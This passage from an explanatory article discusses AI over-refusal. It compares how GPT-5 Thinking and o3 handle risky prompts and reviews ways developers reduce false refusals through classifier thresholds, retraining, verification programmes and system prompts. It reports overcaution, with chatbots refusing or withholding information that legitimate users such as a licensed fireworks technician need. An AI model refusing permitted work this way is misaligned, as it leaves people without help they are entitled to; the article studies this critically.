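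GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 percent of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. In the matched pair, safe completions made answers to these prompts about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale, without making them less safe.

These results are less informative about harmless requests. In the matched pair, helpfulness scores from the automated graders rose only slightly on harmless prompts, but by more than a full point on malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal that adds useful safety information can score 2, so much of the gain on malicious prompts may come from better refusals. Another limitation is that OpenAI tested its own models.

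A safe completion can still be an over-refusal if it leaves out something the user had good reason to need. GPT-5, for example, withheld the pyrogen specifications and recommended the manufacturer's data instead. A licensed fireworks technician would find this more useful than a bare refusal, but would still have to look up the numbers.

### How can developers correct the mistakes?

Raising a classifier's threshold is quick and reduces false positives, but it also lets more harmful content through. Rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier took Anthropic weeks, but it can teach the classifier distinctions that changing the threshold can't. Developers can also correct narrow mistakes without a large rewrite, as seems to have happened with Understanding AI's question about protein.

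Another option is to make exceptions for certain people instead of certain topics. Anthropic's verification programmes give vetted security and life-science professionals access with looser safeguards, while the general version stays strict. Campbell similarly recommends that the system receive authorisation as a separate signal instead of reading it in the prompt. This helps only people who can get approval in time, and students in the middle of an attack may not be able to.

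A preference-trained chatbot has no threshold that the developer can raise to reduce refusals. The developer has to find which comparisons or rewards encouraged refusals, change them and retrain the model, which may also affect its answers on other subjects. Bai and colleagues partly corrected their evasive chatbots by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

Changing a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, is faster than retraining the chatbot. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests on Anthropic's chat service. Similar instructions could presumably discourage needless refusals, although a chatbot may not follow them reliably. Retraining can also teach the chatbot to give a safe partial answer where it used to refuse.
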